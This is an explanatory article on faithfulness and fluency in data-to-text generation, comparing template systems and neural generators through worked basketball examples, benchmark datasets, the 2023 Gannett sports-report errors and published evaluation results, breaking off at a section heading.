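# Faithfulness and fluency in data-to-text generation, and what they show about honest AI

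## What is data-to-text generation, and what makes its output faithful or fluent?

Data-to-text generation produces prose from structured input such as a table, a set of database records or a knowledge graph. It belongs to natural language generation, the part of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that write. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish it by its input from translation and summarisation, which start from existing text.

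One example of data-to-text generation is the Los Angeles Times report on a small earthquake near Beverly Hills on 17 March 2014. A program inserted the readings for time, place and strength into a ready-made text, and the report was out within three minutes. Environment Canada was already generating weather forecasts in English and French in the early 1990s. According to *Neural Methods for Data-to-text Generation* (Sharma, Gogineni and Ramakrishnan, 2024), Bloomberg News produces a third of its content with Cyborg, an in-house system that turns financial reports into articles within seconds. Sports companies use the technique for minor games that have recorded statistics but no reporter covering them. In medicine, researchers have built systems that summarise the monitoring data of babies in intensive care, with more technical detail for doctors than for parents.

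### What to say and how to say it

An invented basketball game illustrates the steps. A box score is a table of a game's statistics, and a player gets a rebound by recovering the ball after a missed shot.

| Team | Points |
|---|---|
| North | 103 |
| South | 95 |

| Player | Team | Points | Rebounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes | North | 27 | 5 |
| Okoro | South | 23 | 17 |

These values are the whole source, meaning the structured data a text is supposed to report. The source has no date, arena or other players.

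Gatt and Krahmer list six tasks involved in turning such a table into text. The first two concern what to say. Content determination means choosing the facts, which here would surely include the final score and Reyes's 27 points, and perhaps Okoro's 17 rebounds. With two players the choice is easy, but the data for a football match may include every pass and foul. Text structuring means putting the chosen facts in order, usually with the result first.

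The other four tasks determine how to say it. Sentence aggregation groups facts into sentences. Lexicalisation chooses the words, such as "beat" or "edged" for an eight-point margin. Referring expression generation determines how to name people and things, such as "Reyes" at first and "he" later. Calling Reyes "the North guard" would require his playing position, which the table lacks. Linguistic realisation supplies the grammar, including word order, verb endings and punctuation.

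Errors of fact can enter at any of these points, including the ones that look purely stylistic. To illustrate aggregation, Gatt and Krahmer take three football goals by Sadio Mané, timed at 12:22, 13:46 and 15:18, and merge them into one sentence about a player who scored three times in less than three minutes. The merged sentence is much easier to read, but it relies on an interval, 2 minutes and 56 seconds, that is not in the data and has to be calculated. A mistake in the subtraction could make the sentence false.

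Older systems usually chose the content and worded it in separate modules that ran one after another. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) point out in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* that neural systems blur this division, since a single network learns to do both at once.

### Three kinds of system

A template system is a program that uses explicit rules to choose a sentence that a person wrote in advance, then fills in values from the data. A football template might read "PLAYER scored for TEAM in the MINUTE minute". Osuji, Ferreira and Davis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, credit such systems with "built-in faithfulness to input", but note that developers must write new templates for each new kind of response and that having few templates makes the text unnatural.

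A neural generator is a trained network that produces text word by word from the source data. Some are fine-tuned models, trained further on pairs of data and text. Others are prompted models, which are general language models given the data and an instruction, with no training for the task. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), a baseline prompt contains a basketball box score in JSON, a common plain-text format for data, and an instruction to summarise the game and "remain faithful to the provided statistics". The two approaches can also be combined. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses large language models as intermediate generators, from which compact models of one to two billion parameters learn the task.

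A hybrid design divides the work between explicit rules and a neural model. In the main method of *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, a language model writes the sentence but puts a pointer to a field in the data where a value should go, and a program replaces the pointer with the value. For the invented game, the model would write "Reyes had [pointer] rebounds", with the pointer referring to the cell for Reyes's rebounds, and the program would insert the 5.

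### Faithfulness, fluency and four features of a flawed text

Suppose a system describes the game like this:

> North beat South 103-95. Reyes led with 27 points and 7 rebounds before a home crowd.

Nothing in the wording would make a reader suspicious, but one who has the table can find two false or doubtful details, one gap, and two words that take arithmetic to check.

The table lists 5 rebounds for Reyes, so the 7 rebounds are a contradiction, a statement that conflicts with the source. The home crowd is an unsupported addition, a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. North may well have played at home, but the table has no column for the venue. Both errors count here as hallucinations, statements that the source does not support, although researchers disagree about what that word covers.

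The text's failure to mention Okoro is an omission, meaning that it left out a source fact it should have reported. Deciding what a text should report requires judgement. Most readers of a game report would want to know that Okoro took 17 rebounds, more than three times as many as Reyes, but they would probably not mind if the text left out Reyes's 5.

"Beat" and "led" are derived claims, which a checker can confirm only by calculation. The table doesn't list a winner, so the checker has to compare 103 with 95, and then 27 with 23 to see that Reyes had the most points. "Led" is also ambiguous, because the sentence can be read as a claim about both points and rebounds, and Reyes led only in points. Derived claims are still legitimate. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset in which a phrase counted as supported if the table stated it directly or if it followed logically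 from the table's contents.

With these pieces in hand, the two main terms are easier to fix. Faithfulness is the degree to which a text says only what its source supports. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *OpeNLGauge*, a method for scoring generated text with language models, treat it as equivalent to precision, and they treat coverage of the source as analogous to recall. Written as fractions:

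- faithfulness = statements that the source supports ÷ all statements in the text
- coverage = source facts that the text reports correctly ÷ source facts that it should report

The flawed description contains roughly six statements: North won, the score was 103-95, Reyes led the scoring, Reyes had 27 points, Reyes had 7 rebounds, and there was a home crowd. The table supports four of them, so the description's faithfulness is 4/6, or 0.67. Counting each team's points separately would give 5/7, or about 0.71, so the score is hard to interpret without the counting rule. For coverage, suppose the text should report all six point and rebound figures in the table. It gets 103, 95 and 27 right, misreports the 5, and leaves out the 23 and the 17, so its coverage is 3/6.

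An omission lowers coverage but not faithfulness. For example, the text "North scored 103 points" is completely faithful even though it leaves out who won.

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is, regardless of its accuracy. Kartáč and colleagues add that the text should be easy to understand. The definition doesn't involve the source, so a judge could rate fluency without seeing the table. Faithfulness and fluency can therefore vary independently, as four descriptions of the same game illustrate.

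| | Fluent | Not fluent |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | North beat South 103-95. Reyes scored 27 points for North, and Okoro had 23 points and 17 rebounds for South. | North 103, South 95, of North the win. Reyes 27 points having, and Okoro rebounds 17. |
| **Unfaithful** | North beat South 103-95. Reyes led with 27 points and 7 rebounds before a home crowd. | South 103 the win has at North 95. Okoro rebounds 5 before crowd home. |

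The text at the top right would irritate readers but not misinform them. The text at the bottom left is more troublesome because readers can't tell from its style which details are wrong. Parikh and colleagues define hallucination as this kind of text, which is fluent but not faithful to the source.

A text can be faithful to its source and still be false, for example if a scorekeeper entered a wrong number. Faithfulness also differs from honesty, which depends on what a speaker believes.

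### Why researchers use this setting, and the data they use

When a chatbot answers a question about history, a checker must first decide what to check the answer against, and may never find a source that settles it. A box score is complete and short, so someone checking a basketball summary can find the cell that holds a given number. Wiseman and colleagues chose basketball summaries partly because they mainly convey what is in the database, which makes it reasonable to judge a generated text by its fidelity to that database. Structured data also lets researchers test whether a system can compare and calculate.

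Most of the research uses a handful of public datasets. Each pairs structured inputs with reference texts, which are human-written descriptions used for training or scoring. Osuji and colleagues reviewed 90 studies from 2017 to 2022 and found WebNLG and E2E in 24 studies each, RotoWire in 14 and ToTTo in 4. These four datasets differ a good deal in what a system receives and how much it must decide.

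E2E has some of the simplest inputs. Each is a list of three to eight attributes of a restaurant, for example: name, Loch Fyne; type, restaurant; food, French; price, less than £20; family-friendly, yes. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, collected 50,602 instances from crowd workers. The workers saw the attributes as pictures instead of a written list, because earlier work had found that pictures led to more natural sentences. They could skip attributes that seemed unimportant.

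Each input in the WebNLG dataset is a set of triples, which are single facts in the form of subject, relation and object. One input links the football club AC Cesena to its manager, Massimo Drago, and Drago to two other clubs. *Neural data-to-text generation* (2019) reports that the dataset has 25,298 texts for 9,674 sets of up to seven triples. Five of its fifteen subject areas appear only in the test portion, so systems are also tested on kinds of facts they weren't trained on. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes the task as putting given content into words, so any triple missing from the text is an omission, with no judgement needed. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) later added Russian and the reverse task of recovering triples from text. Newer systems are still tested on knowledge-graph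 benchmarks, as in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026).

ToTTo is a dataset of Wikipedia tables with more than 120,000 training examples on a wide range of topics. A system receives a table in which some cells are highlighted and must write one sentence about those cells. The median table has 87 cells, of which three are highlighted, so most of the content has already been selected, but the system must still word the sentence and make some inferences. Kartáč and colleagues found that even medium-sized open-weight language models often hallucinated when they received full ToTTo tables, so they gave the models only the highlighted cells.

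RotoWire is a dataset of about 4,900 real basketball games, a large-scale version of the invented example. Its inputs are box scores averaging 628 records, each with a type, an entity and a value (points, Reyes, 27). Professionals wrote the reference texts, which average 337 words, for fans of fantasy basketball, a game scored using real athletes' statistics. Nobody tells the system which records to mention, so there is no fixed list against which to count omissions.

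The human-written texts do not always keep to the source, even though the source may be complete in all four datasets. Novikova and colleagues examined 50 pairs from E2E and found that 40 per cent of the texts either added or omitted information. One of the three descriptions they print for Loch Fyne says the restaurant serves wine and cheese, which is not in the input. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reproduces an example in which the input describes a cheap pub with English food, but the crowd worker's sentence mentions Tuscan beef at £10.50.

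The gap between text and data is wider in RotoWire. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that only 60 per cent of the content in its summaries can be traced to the data records. The rest includes remarks about earlier games and opinions about how a team played, which sports writers naturally add but are not in the box score. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) addressed this by trimming material that the box score does not support.

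When Parikh and colleagues built ToTTo, they started from sentences that Wikipedia editors had written and asked annotators to delete every phrase that the table did not support. One original sentence said that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a German under-23 title before the 1995 World Championships, and this claim was deleted because the title was not in the table. The deletions changed 85.3 per cent of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens, roughly words and punctuation marks. Without this editing, a network learns from examples whose target text includes details missing from the table, such as a home crowd.

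## Why do templates and neural generators make different mistakes?

A template system makes mistakes where the person who wrote its sentences and rules made an error or didn't foresee a case. A neural generator learns from text how likely each word is to follow others, and its mistakes come from those probabilities.

### A template system at work

For the invented game, in which North beat South 103-95, a developer might write three templates, each with a condition for its use.

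| Condition | Template |
|---|---|
| The margin is under 20 points | WINNER beat LOSER SCORE. |
| The margin is 20 points or more | WINNER routed LOSER SCORE. |
| The player is one of the game's two top scorers | PLAYER had POINTS points and REBOUNDS rebounds for TEAM. |

The program begins by selecting facts, here the final score and the figures for Reyes and Okoro. It then tests the conditions. The margin is 103 − 95 = 8, so the program chooses "beat" and not "routed", and both players qualify for the third template. Next it fills the slots, which gives one sentence about the result and two about players. Finally, a joining rule links the two player sentences with "and":

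> North beat South 103-95. Reyes had 27 points and 5 rebounds for North, and Okoro had 23 points and 17 rebounds for South.

Real systems can do much more than this. *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation* (van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune, 2005) describes GoalGetter, which produced football reports in Dutch. Given a record with the team Ajax, the player Kluivert, minute 38 and the goal type "penalty", it could produce the equivalent of "Kluivert scored a penalty in the 38th minute". It could use this sentence's template only if the report had already given the result and this was the first goal not yet mentioned. The player slot could take "Kluivert", "the striker" or "he", depending on the context. The program built every combination of slot fillers, discarded those that broke the rules for pronouns or did not fit the preceding text, and picked one of the rest at random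 for variety. Van Deemter and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates template systems from linguistically more ambitious ones.

The first condition in the table above mishandles ties. A margin of 0 is under 20, so for a 98-98 tie the program would write "North beat South 98-98", assuming it treats the first team listed as the winner. Basketball games go to overtime when the scores are level, so the developer might not notice the mistake until someone reused the templates for football. Missing data can also cause errors. If the scorekeeper leaves Okoro's rebounds blank and the program doesn't test for blanks, it will print "Okoro had 23 points and rebounds for South".

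A fixed phrase can be false even when the program fills every slot correctly. Wiseman and colleagues built a simple template system to compare with their neural networks, adapting some of its sentences from human-written summaries. The closing sentence had the next opponents' names written into it, so after every game the program printed that one team would next host the Dallas Mavericks and the other would travel to play the Bulls. The system also described the six top scorers in six sentences of the same form, which were accurate but tedious to read.

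Templates can also fail on inputs that nobody planned for. If officials abandoned a game at half-time with North ahead 50-44, the three templates would report an ordinary win. The developer would need to add a field for abandoned games to the data and write a rule that uses it.

### The Gannett sports stories

Several of these problems appeared together in August 2023 at the American newspaper company Gannett. The Columbus Dispatch and other Gannett papers had published dozens of reports on high school games, which software from the company Lede AI produced from simple box scores. According to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023), a soccer report of 19 August began by reporting that the Worthington Christian WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT had defeated the Westerville North LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT 2-1. Both labels were still in square brackets where the teams' nicknames belonged.

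Lede AI's product was a template system, although Axios discussed the episode as part of newsrooms' experiments with generative AI. Jay Allred, the company's co-founder, explained how it worked in an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The program sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout, an overtime game or a fourth-quarter comeback, and inserted the game's details into templates that people had written and checked. Allred blamed the unfilled labels on bugs in code written specially for Gannett.

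The stock phrases had a different origin. Allred said that a person wrote "close encounter of the athletic kind", which readers had mocked, and that it had been in the library for years. The interviewer, Micah Loewinger, had counted more than 140 articles from that year on Richland Source, the Ohio news site where Allred's team first used the program, that contained this phrase or a similar one. The teams in the soccer report with the unfilled labels had scored three goals, but the report also contained the line "The scoreboard was in hibernation", as TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback* noted. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, a reprinted CNN report, found identical language in several Gannett papers, and also found stories that repeated the date of the game within a few paragraphs.

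Gannett paused the tool in all its local markets. In a note added to the repaired stories, the Dispatch mentioned errors of "coding, programming or style", not wrong scores. Allred maintained that the output was accurate as long as the data was, although the data often came from fans who recorded results themselves. He also said that the awkward phrases could be removed simply by deleting them from the database. A template error recurs in every game that meets its condition, but once someone finds the faulty line, correcting it removes the error everywhere.

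### Predicting the next word

A neural generator has no list of sentences and conditions that a developer could inspect and correct in this way. It builds a text one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time). At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source and the words so far. The probability of the whole text is the product of these steps:

P(text | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

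The network that Wiseman and colleagues built in 2017 turned each record in the box score into a list of numbers representing its type, entity and value. An attention layer then gave each record a weight, which determined how much it influenced the next word. After "Reyes had 27 points and", the record for Reyes's rebounds should get most of the weight, and "5" should get most of the probability.

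Training adjusts the network so that the reference texts become more probable. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, a paper on summarising news articles, give the standard quantity to minimise:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over t = 1 to T, of log P(reference word t)

Here T is the number of words in the reference text. If the reference has "5" and the network gives "5" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that word is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. With a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, and training pushes the probability up.

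The table is only an input to this calculation, and nothing in the formula checks the text against it. If the writer of the reference typed 7 by mistake, or mentioned a home crowd that isn't in the table, training still raises the probability of that text. The loss also doesn't distinguish factual errors from harmless differences in wording. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) points out that there are often many ways to communicate the same message. But when the reference has "beat", a network that prefers "edged" incurs a loss, just like one that prefers a wrong number.

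During training, the network predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference text, but when it writes a new text, it predicts each word from its own earlier words, including any that are wrong.

### Copying a value from the table

Early networks of this kind had trouble with exact figures and unusual names, partly because a name outside the fixed vocabulary could not appear in the text at all. A common remedy was the copy mechanism, which lets the network take a word directly from the source. In the version by See and colleagues, the probability of the next word w is

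P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (the sum of aᵢ over all source positions i that contain w)

P_vocab is the ordinary distribution over the vocabulary, and aᵢ is the attention on position i of the source. At every step, the network also computes p_gen, a number between 0 and 1. The closer p_gen is to 1, the more the network generates from the vocabulary instead of copying from the source.

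Suppose the invented report has reached Reyes's rebound count, and p_gen is 0.2. The other figures below are also made up.

| Next word | P_vocab | Attention on cells with this value | P(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Reyes's rebounds) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.58 |
| 17 (Okoro's rebounds) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.164 |
| 7 (not in the table) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.15 + 0 = 0.03 |

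Without copying, the network would give "7" a higher probability than "5", but copying makes "7" very unlikely because no cell contains it. Copying is therefore good at suppressing numbers and names that do not occur in the source.

Copying does much less to prevent a real value from appearing in the wrong place. If the attention falls on Okoro's row instead of Reyes's, the network will copy "17" and credit Reyes with Okoro's rebounds. The formula also adds up the attention on every cell with the same value, so it doesn't identify which record a copied number came from. Wiseman and colleagues faced this problem in training, so they treated a number in a reference as copied from any record with the same value whose player or team appeared in the same sentence. If Reyes had 5 rebounds and 5 assists, both records would count as the origin of a "5" in a sentence about him, whichever one the writer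 meant.

The copy mechanism does not control the words that the network generates itself, such as "before a home crowd", or the choice of what to leave out. Even a text made up almost entirely of copied words can be unfaithful. See and colleagues print a summary of an article about Muhammadu Buhari, then newly elected president of Nigeria, in which he plans to fight corruption in the country's northeast. They label the summary accurate but repetitive. In the article, however, Buhari promised to fight corruption in Nigeria generally and to curb violence in the northeast, so the summary combines parts of two different promises. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, traced factual errors in such summaries to attention moving wrongly from one part of the article to another.

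A basketball summary from Wiseman and colleagues' best copying network shows the same limits. It mixes up the two teams' win-loss records and has the Houston Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets, 49-49. It correctly states that Utah beat the Rockets in Salt Lake City, but later has the Rockets winning in front of their home crowd.

### Where neural hallucinations come from

One suspected reason neural generators add unsupported facts is that their training texts don't always match the tables. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) calls a reference text divergent if it contains information that nobody could get from the table. It gives an example from WikiBio, a dataset of 728,321 tables, each paired automatically with the first sentence of the matching Wikipedia article. The table for Michael Dahlquist gives his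 dates, his birthplace of Seattle and his occupation as a drummer. The reference adds that he played in the band Silkworm, which the table does not mention. A network trained on many such pairs can learn that a sentence about a drummer should name a band, and if the table doesn't name one, the network has to get the name from somewhere else. The paper's invented example of a bad output puts Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead.

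Dhingra and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the WikiBio references they checked contained extra information. The figure is approximate, because the three workers who judged each pair often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer from a table. Automatic pairing also causes subtler mismatches. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) explains that when a program searches a whole Wikipedia page for a sentence that resembles the table, the sentence it finds may cover an arbitrary selection of cells and contain pronouns that refer to earlier text.

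References written by people can have the same problem. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, report that workers who saw restaurant attributes as pictures tended to leave out facts that are hard to draw, such as the place being a restaurant. The researchers therefore used pictures for only 20 per cent of the E2E dataset and written lists for the rest.

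Dhingra and colleagues were studying how to score texts, so they did not test whether divergent references cause hallucination. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser tested the effects of mismatched training data in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019). They kept the E2E texts and corrected the inputs to match. For example, if a worker had written that the coffee shop Cotto was in the city centre when the input had it by the river, a script changed the input to "city centre". They trained the same network, TGen, on four versions of the data and counted errors as a percentage of the facts in the input.

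| Training data | Omitted | Added | Wrong value | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.77 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| Only additions corrected | 13.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 13.09 |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.26 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.61 |
| Fully corrected | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Fully correcting the training inputs removed 94 per cent of TGen's errors, and 97 per cent in a version that also re-ranked its candidate sentences by how well they matched the input. Fluency fell only slightly. The experiment is strong evidence that mismatched training data makes a network unfaithful, but the errors that disappeared were nearly all omissions. Additions were rare from the start, and a manual check of 100 outputs from the network trained on the original data found none. Correcting the inputs also raised the number of distinct inputs in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362, and this greater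 variety may account for part of the gain. The error rate of a second network, SC-LSTM, fell only from 31.5 to 29.4 per cent.

The argument that a network learns to add things from additions in its references therefore depends more on the form of the training loss than on this experiment. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) gives the argument some support. In most domains, a model made more errors when trained on automatically built references than when trained on the human-written texts of WebNLG, but the two training sets also differed in other ways.

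A network can also make mistakes by producing a familiar phrase that the data don't support. Dušek and colleagues note that earlier studies attributed hallucination to memorising "which words go together". Wiseman and colleagues explain the Rockets' home crowd the same way, since winning in front of one's home crowd is a stock expression in game reports. The network produced the phrase even though its input marked each player as home or away. This kind of error can occur even if every reference text is accurate, because the phrase would still become probable after a mention of a win.

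Neural generators can also confuse similar records. Reyes's and Okoro's rebounds have the same record type and differ only in the player and the number, and a real RotoWire box score has many records this similar. A template system finds the right cell by its row and column labels. A neural generator has to learn which cell to attend to, and if its attention is slightly off, it produces a fluent sentence with another player's number.

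### Prompting a model without training it on pairs

A large language model can be prompted to describe a table without training on WikiBio-style pairs, so it cannot learn from their stray band names to add facts to this kind of table. The user can also ask it directly to be faithful to the data. But most such models still choose each word by its probability given the data and the words so far, and their general training has included a lot of ordinary sports writing. They may therefore still use a familiar phrase that the data does not support, or take a value from a similar-looking cell.

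Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, tested mostly small open models, none of them among the strongest of that year. In one of their examples, a model mistakes an entry in the "Organization" column for an award. In another, a model lists the rows of a table but leaves out one date. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to use only the table and not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything, the share of its answers with such an error fell only from 14.0 to 12.5 per cent. They also noticed that after a first mistake a model often repeated it, relying more on its own earlier words than on the table.

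Further training on data and text can help or hurt, even when the references are good. In the cross-domain experiments, fine-tuning on WebNLG made a 32-billion-parameter model more faithful on four of five new kinds of data. It made a 1.7-billion-parameter version worse overall, and on weather data that version's errors rose from 6.1 to 16.7 per text. The large model got worse only on mobile phone specifications. The researchers suspect that it had already learned a lot about phones in its general training and that fine-tuning made it use less of that knowledge. Such knowledge helps when it agrees with the table, but it can also lead the model to include a detail that is true of the phone but missing from the table, which counts as an unsupported addition.

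Fine-tuning can also change the kind of error a model makes. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) used the ToTTo dataset and checked a sample of outputs by hand. In that sample, fine-tuning made models more likely to replace the name of one person or thing with that of another. Unsupported phrases in the references probably didn't cause these errors, because annotators had already removed such phrases from the dataset.

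## What did direct comparisons up to 2024 find?

Between 2017 and 2024, several research groups gave template systems and neural generators the same data and compared the texts. Handwritten templates usually produced fewer factual errors, although by 2020 the best neural generators were about as accurate on short inputs. Later language models have made these results out of date.

### The RotoWire experiment

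The widest gap came from RotoWire, the dataset of real basketball games. Wiseman and colleagues trained several neural networks on 3,398 game summaries and compared them with their simple template system, which wrote one sentence about the result, six about the top scorers and one about the next games. A separate program extracted facts from each text, such as "Reyes, points, 27", and looked them up in the box score. The researchers also calculated BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts. The table shows their results on the development data, the games used for tuning.

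| | Template system | Best neural network | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts that match the box score | 99.35% | 71.07% | 91.77% |
| Number of these matching facts per text | 49.7 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Recall: share of the human writers' facts that the text includes | 65.5% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Share of the text's facts that the human writers also chose | 18.3% | 21.9% | 100% |
| BLEU | 6.87 | 14.46 | 100 |

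By these figures, the network's texts had about five wrong facts each and the template system's about 0.3, even though the latter contained four times as many correct facts. The results on the test games were almost the same, with 99.30 per cent correct for the template system and 71.82 per cent for the network. The human writers' 91.77 per cent probably reflects mistakes by the extraction program as well as by the writers. The template system's uniform sentences were easier for the program to process, which may account for some of that system's lead.

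BLEU ranked the two systems in the opposite order, scoring the network about twice as high as the template system. The template system's six player sentences all have the same form and share few phrases with a sports writer's prose, however accurate they are. The network learned from such prose and reproduces many of its phrases. Wiseman and colleagues concluded that BLEU mainly rewards fluent text.

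The template system had high recall largely because it reported so much. It gave eight figures for each of six players, which covered much of what a writer might mention, along with many details that no writer would include. The human writers had chosen fewer than one in five of the facts it reported.

Some of the original figures were also wrong. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, report that the extraction code had skipped numbers written as words, such as "seven rebounds". The networks often wrote numbers this way, while the template system used digits. With corrected code and a repaired dataset, the template system had 54 correct facts per text and the best 2017 network about 24, so the ratio between them fell from four to a little over two. The gap in accuracy narrowed only slightly, to 99.9 per cent for the template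 system against 75.1 per cent for the network.

### An invented fact that the score did not register

The template system's near-perfect score is misleading in one respect. Every report ended with the same sentence about the next game, naming the Mavericks and the Bulls. None of the 39 types of record in the box score, such as points, rebounds and a team's wins, concerns the next game, so the sentence was always unsupported and nearly always false.

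The extraction program searched each sentence for the name of a player, team or city together with a number, then predicted which type of record the pair expressed. The sentence about the next games contains several names but no number, so the program extracted no fact from it that could be marked wrong, and the sentence did not affect the score.

If we count the two invented fixtures as two false statements per text, the template system's accuracy falls from 99.35 to about 95.5 per cent. That is still far above the network's 71 per cent, and the network's score also excludes its invented claims about upcoming games and home crowds.

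People overlooked the sentence about the next games too. Puduppully and colleagues print the template system's reports on two games, Washington's win over Denver and Golden State's win over Boston. In both reports, the winner plays the Mavericks next and the loser plays the Bulls, yet the researchers describe the reports as agreeing with the box score throughout. Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter, in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), call such a sentence "pure hallucination" when the system had no information about the next game, but they would not count it as an error if it happened to be true.

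### What human readers found in the basketball reports

Wiseman and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare sentences about 20 games with the box scores. The workers counted an average of 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence in the human-written summaries and between 1.16 and 2.31 in the networks' texts. The type of network with the best automatic scores averaged 1.48 contradicted facts and 3.05 supported ones per sentence. The workers did not check the template system's texts, so the study does not test the 99 per cent figure against human judgement.

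Puduppully and colleagues filled the gap a year later with a study of 30 games. They included the template system, the best 2017 network and their own new network, which first chose which records to mention and in what order, then wrote the text. In a second task, workers compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one. The last three columns show how often they preferred a system's text minus how often they preferred the other text, in percentage points.

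| | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence | Grammar | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 2.98 | 0.28 | 11.78 | 16.00 | 13.78 |
| Template system | 6.98 | 0.21 | −0.89 | −4.89 | 1.33 |
| Best 2017 network | 3.19 | 1.09 | −4.22 | −4.89 | −6.44 |
| Planning network | 4.90 | 0.90 | −2.44 | −2.44 | −3.55 |

The template system had about as few contradictions as the human writers. It was also more fluent than one might expect. Workers found its reports no less coherent than the 2017 network's, and it scored higher on grammar than either network, although its lead over the planning network was not statistically significant. The networks of that time often repeated themselves in long texts or mixed up the teams. For example, the planning network wrote in one report that the Denver Nuggets were preparing to host the Denver Nuggets.

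Later studies also found the template system better on facts. In *Table-to-Text Generation with Effective Hierarchical Encoder on Three Dimensions* (2019), three graduates who knew basketball found the most supported and fewest contradicted facts in the template system's texts. They also judged these texts more grammatical and concise than those of three neural models, but less coherent. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) again found significantly more supported facts in the template system's texts than in those of a newer neural model. Its raters were told to ignore hallucinations, apparently meaning statements that the box score neither supports nor contradicts, so the invented fixtures would not have counted there either.

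### One step or several on WebNLG

The 2017 RotoWire networks went from data to words in a single step. In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Thiago Castro Ferreira and three colleagues tested whether networks do better when they follow the traditional sequence of tasks. They built a pipeline of five modules for WebNLG, the dataset of knowledge-graph triples. The modules put the triples in order, divided them into sentences, chose a wording with gaps for the names, filled in the names, and corrected the verb forms and articles. The researchers compared this pipeline with an end-to-end network, which turned the triples directly into text. They built each design in two versions, one with a GRU, which processes its input one token at a time, and one with a Transformer, which can process the whole input at once.

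Thirty-five crowd workers rated the texts for 223 inputs from 1 to 7 on how fluent they were and how clearly they expressed the data. Some inputs came from subject areas in the training data ("seen") and others from areas outside it ("unseen"). Two of the researchers also checked the texts for a sample of 75 inputs, without knowing which system had written which text. The last column gives the share of texts in that sample that contained more information than the input.

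| | Expresses the data: seen | Expresses the data: unseen | Fluency: seen | Fluency: unseen | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU pipeline | 5.48 | 4.67 | 5.51 | 4.91 | 1% |
| Transformer pipeline | 5.49 | 3.64 | 5.53 | 4.05 | 8% |
| End-to-end GRU | 5.21 | 3.03 | 5.40 | 3.45 | 41% |
| End-to-end Transformer | 5.15 | 3.81 | 5.38 | 4.32 | 53% |
| UPF-FORGe (rule-based) | 5.35 | 5.24 | 5.43 | 5.51 | 0% |
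| Human writers | 5.80 | 5.63 | 5.82 | 5.63 | 12% |

The ratings were close on seen areas, but on unseen areas the end-to-end networks often wrote about something else. One input described Ace Wilder, a songwriter and solo singer born in Sweden in 1982. The end-to-end Transformer produced a sentence about the test pilot Elliot See, who was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis. The GRU pipeline correctly described Wilder as a songwriter born in Sweden, but left out the birth year and the fact that Wilder is a solo singer. The end-to-end GRU's BLEU score fell from 57.2 on seen areas to 6.3 on unseen ones, while the GRU pipeline's fell from 55.8 to 38.6.

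The researchers concluded that pipelines cope better with unfamiliar data, but their human ratings clearly support this only for the GRU. With the Transformer, the end-to-end version was rated slightly higher than the pipeline on unseen areas. Some of the pipelines' success also came from rules, which made the neural pipeline partly a hybrid design on unseen data. The neural module for names matched the reference text 70 per cent of the time on seen areas and 7 per cent on unseen ones, so the researchers copied unfamiliar names directly from the data. They also used special rules for dates and numbers.

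UPF-FORGe, a rule-based pipeline from an earlier WebNLG competition, held up best on unseen subject areas, and the two researchers found no extra information in its texts. But its developers knew all the subject areas when they designed it, so none was really unseen for it. On seen areas, where the comparison is fairer, both neural pipelines received slightly higher ratings for expressing the data.

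### Template entries in the E2E challenge

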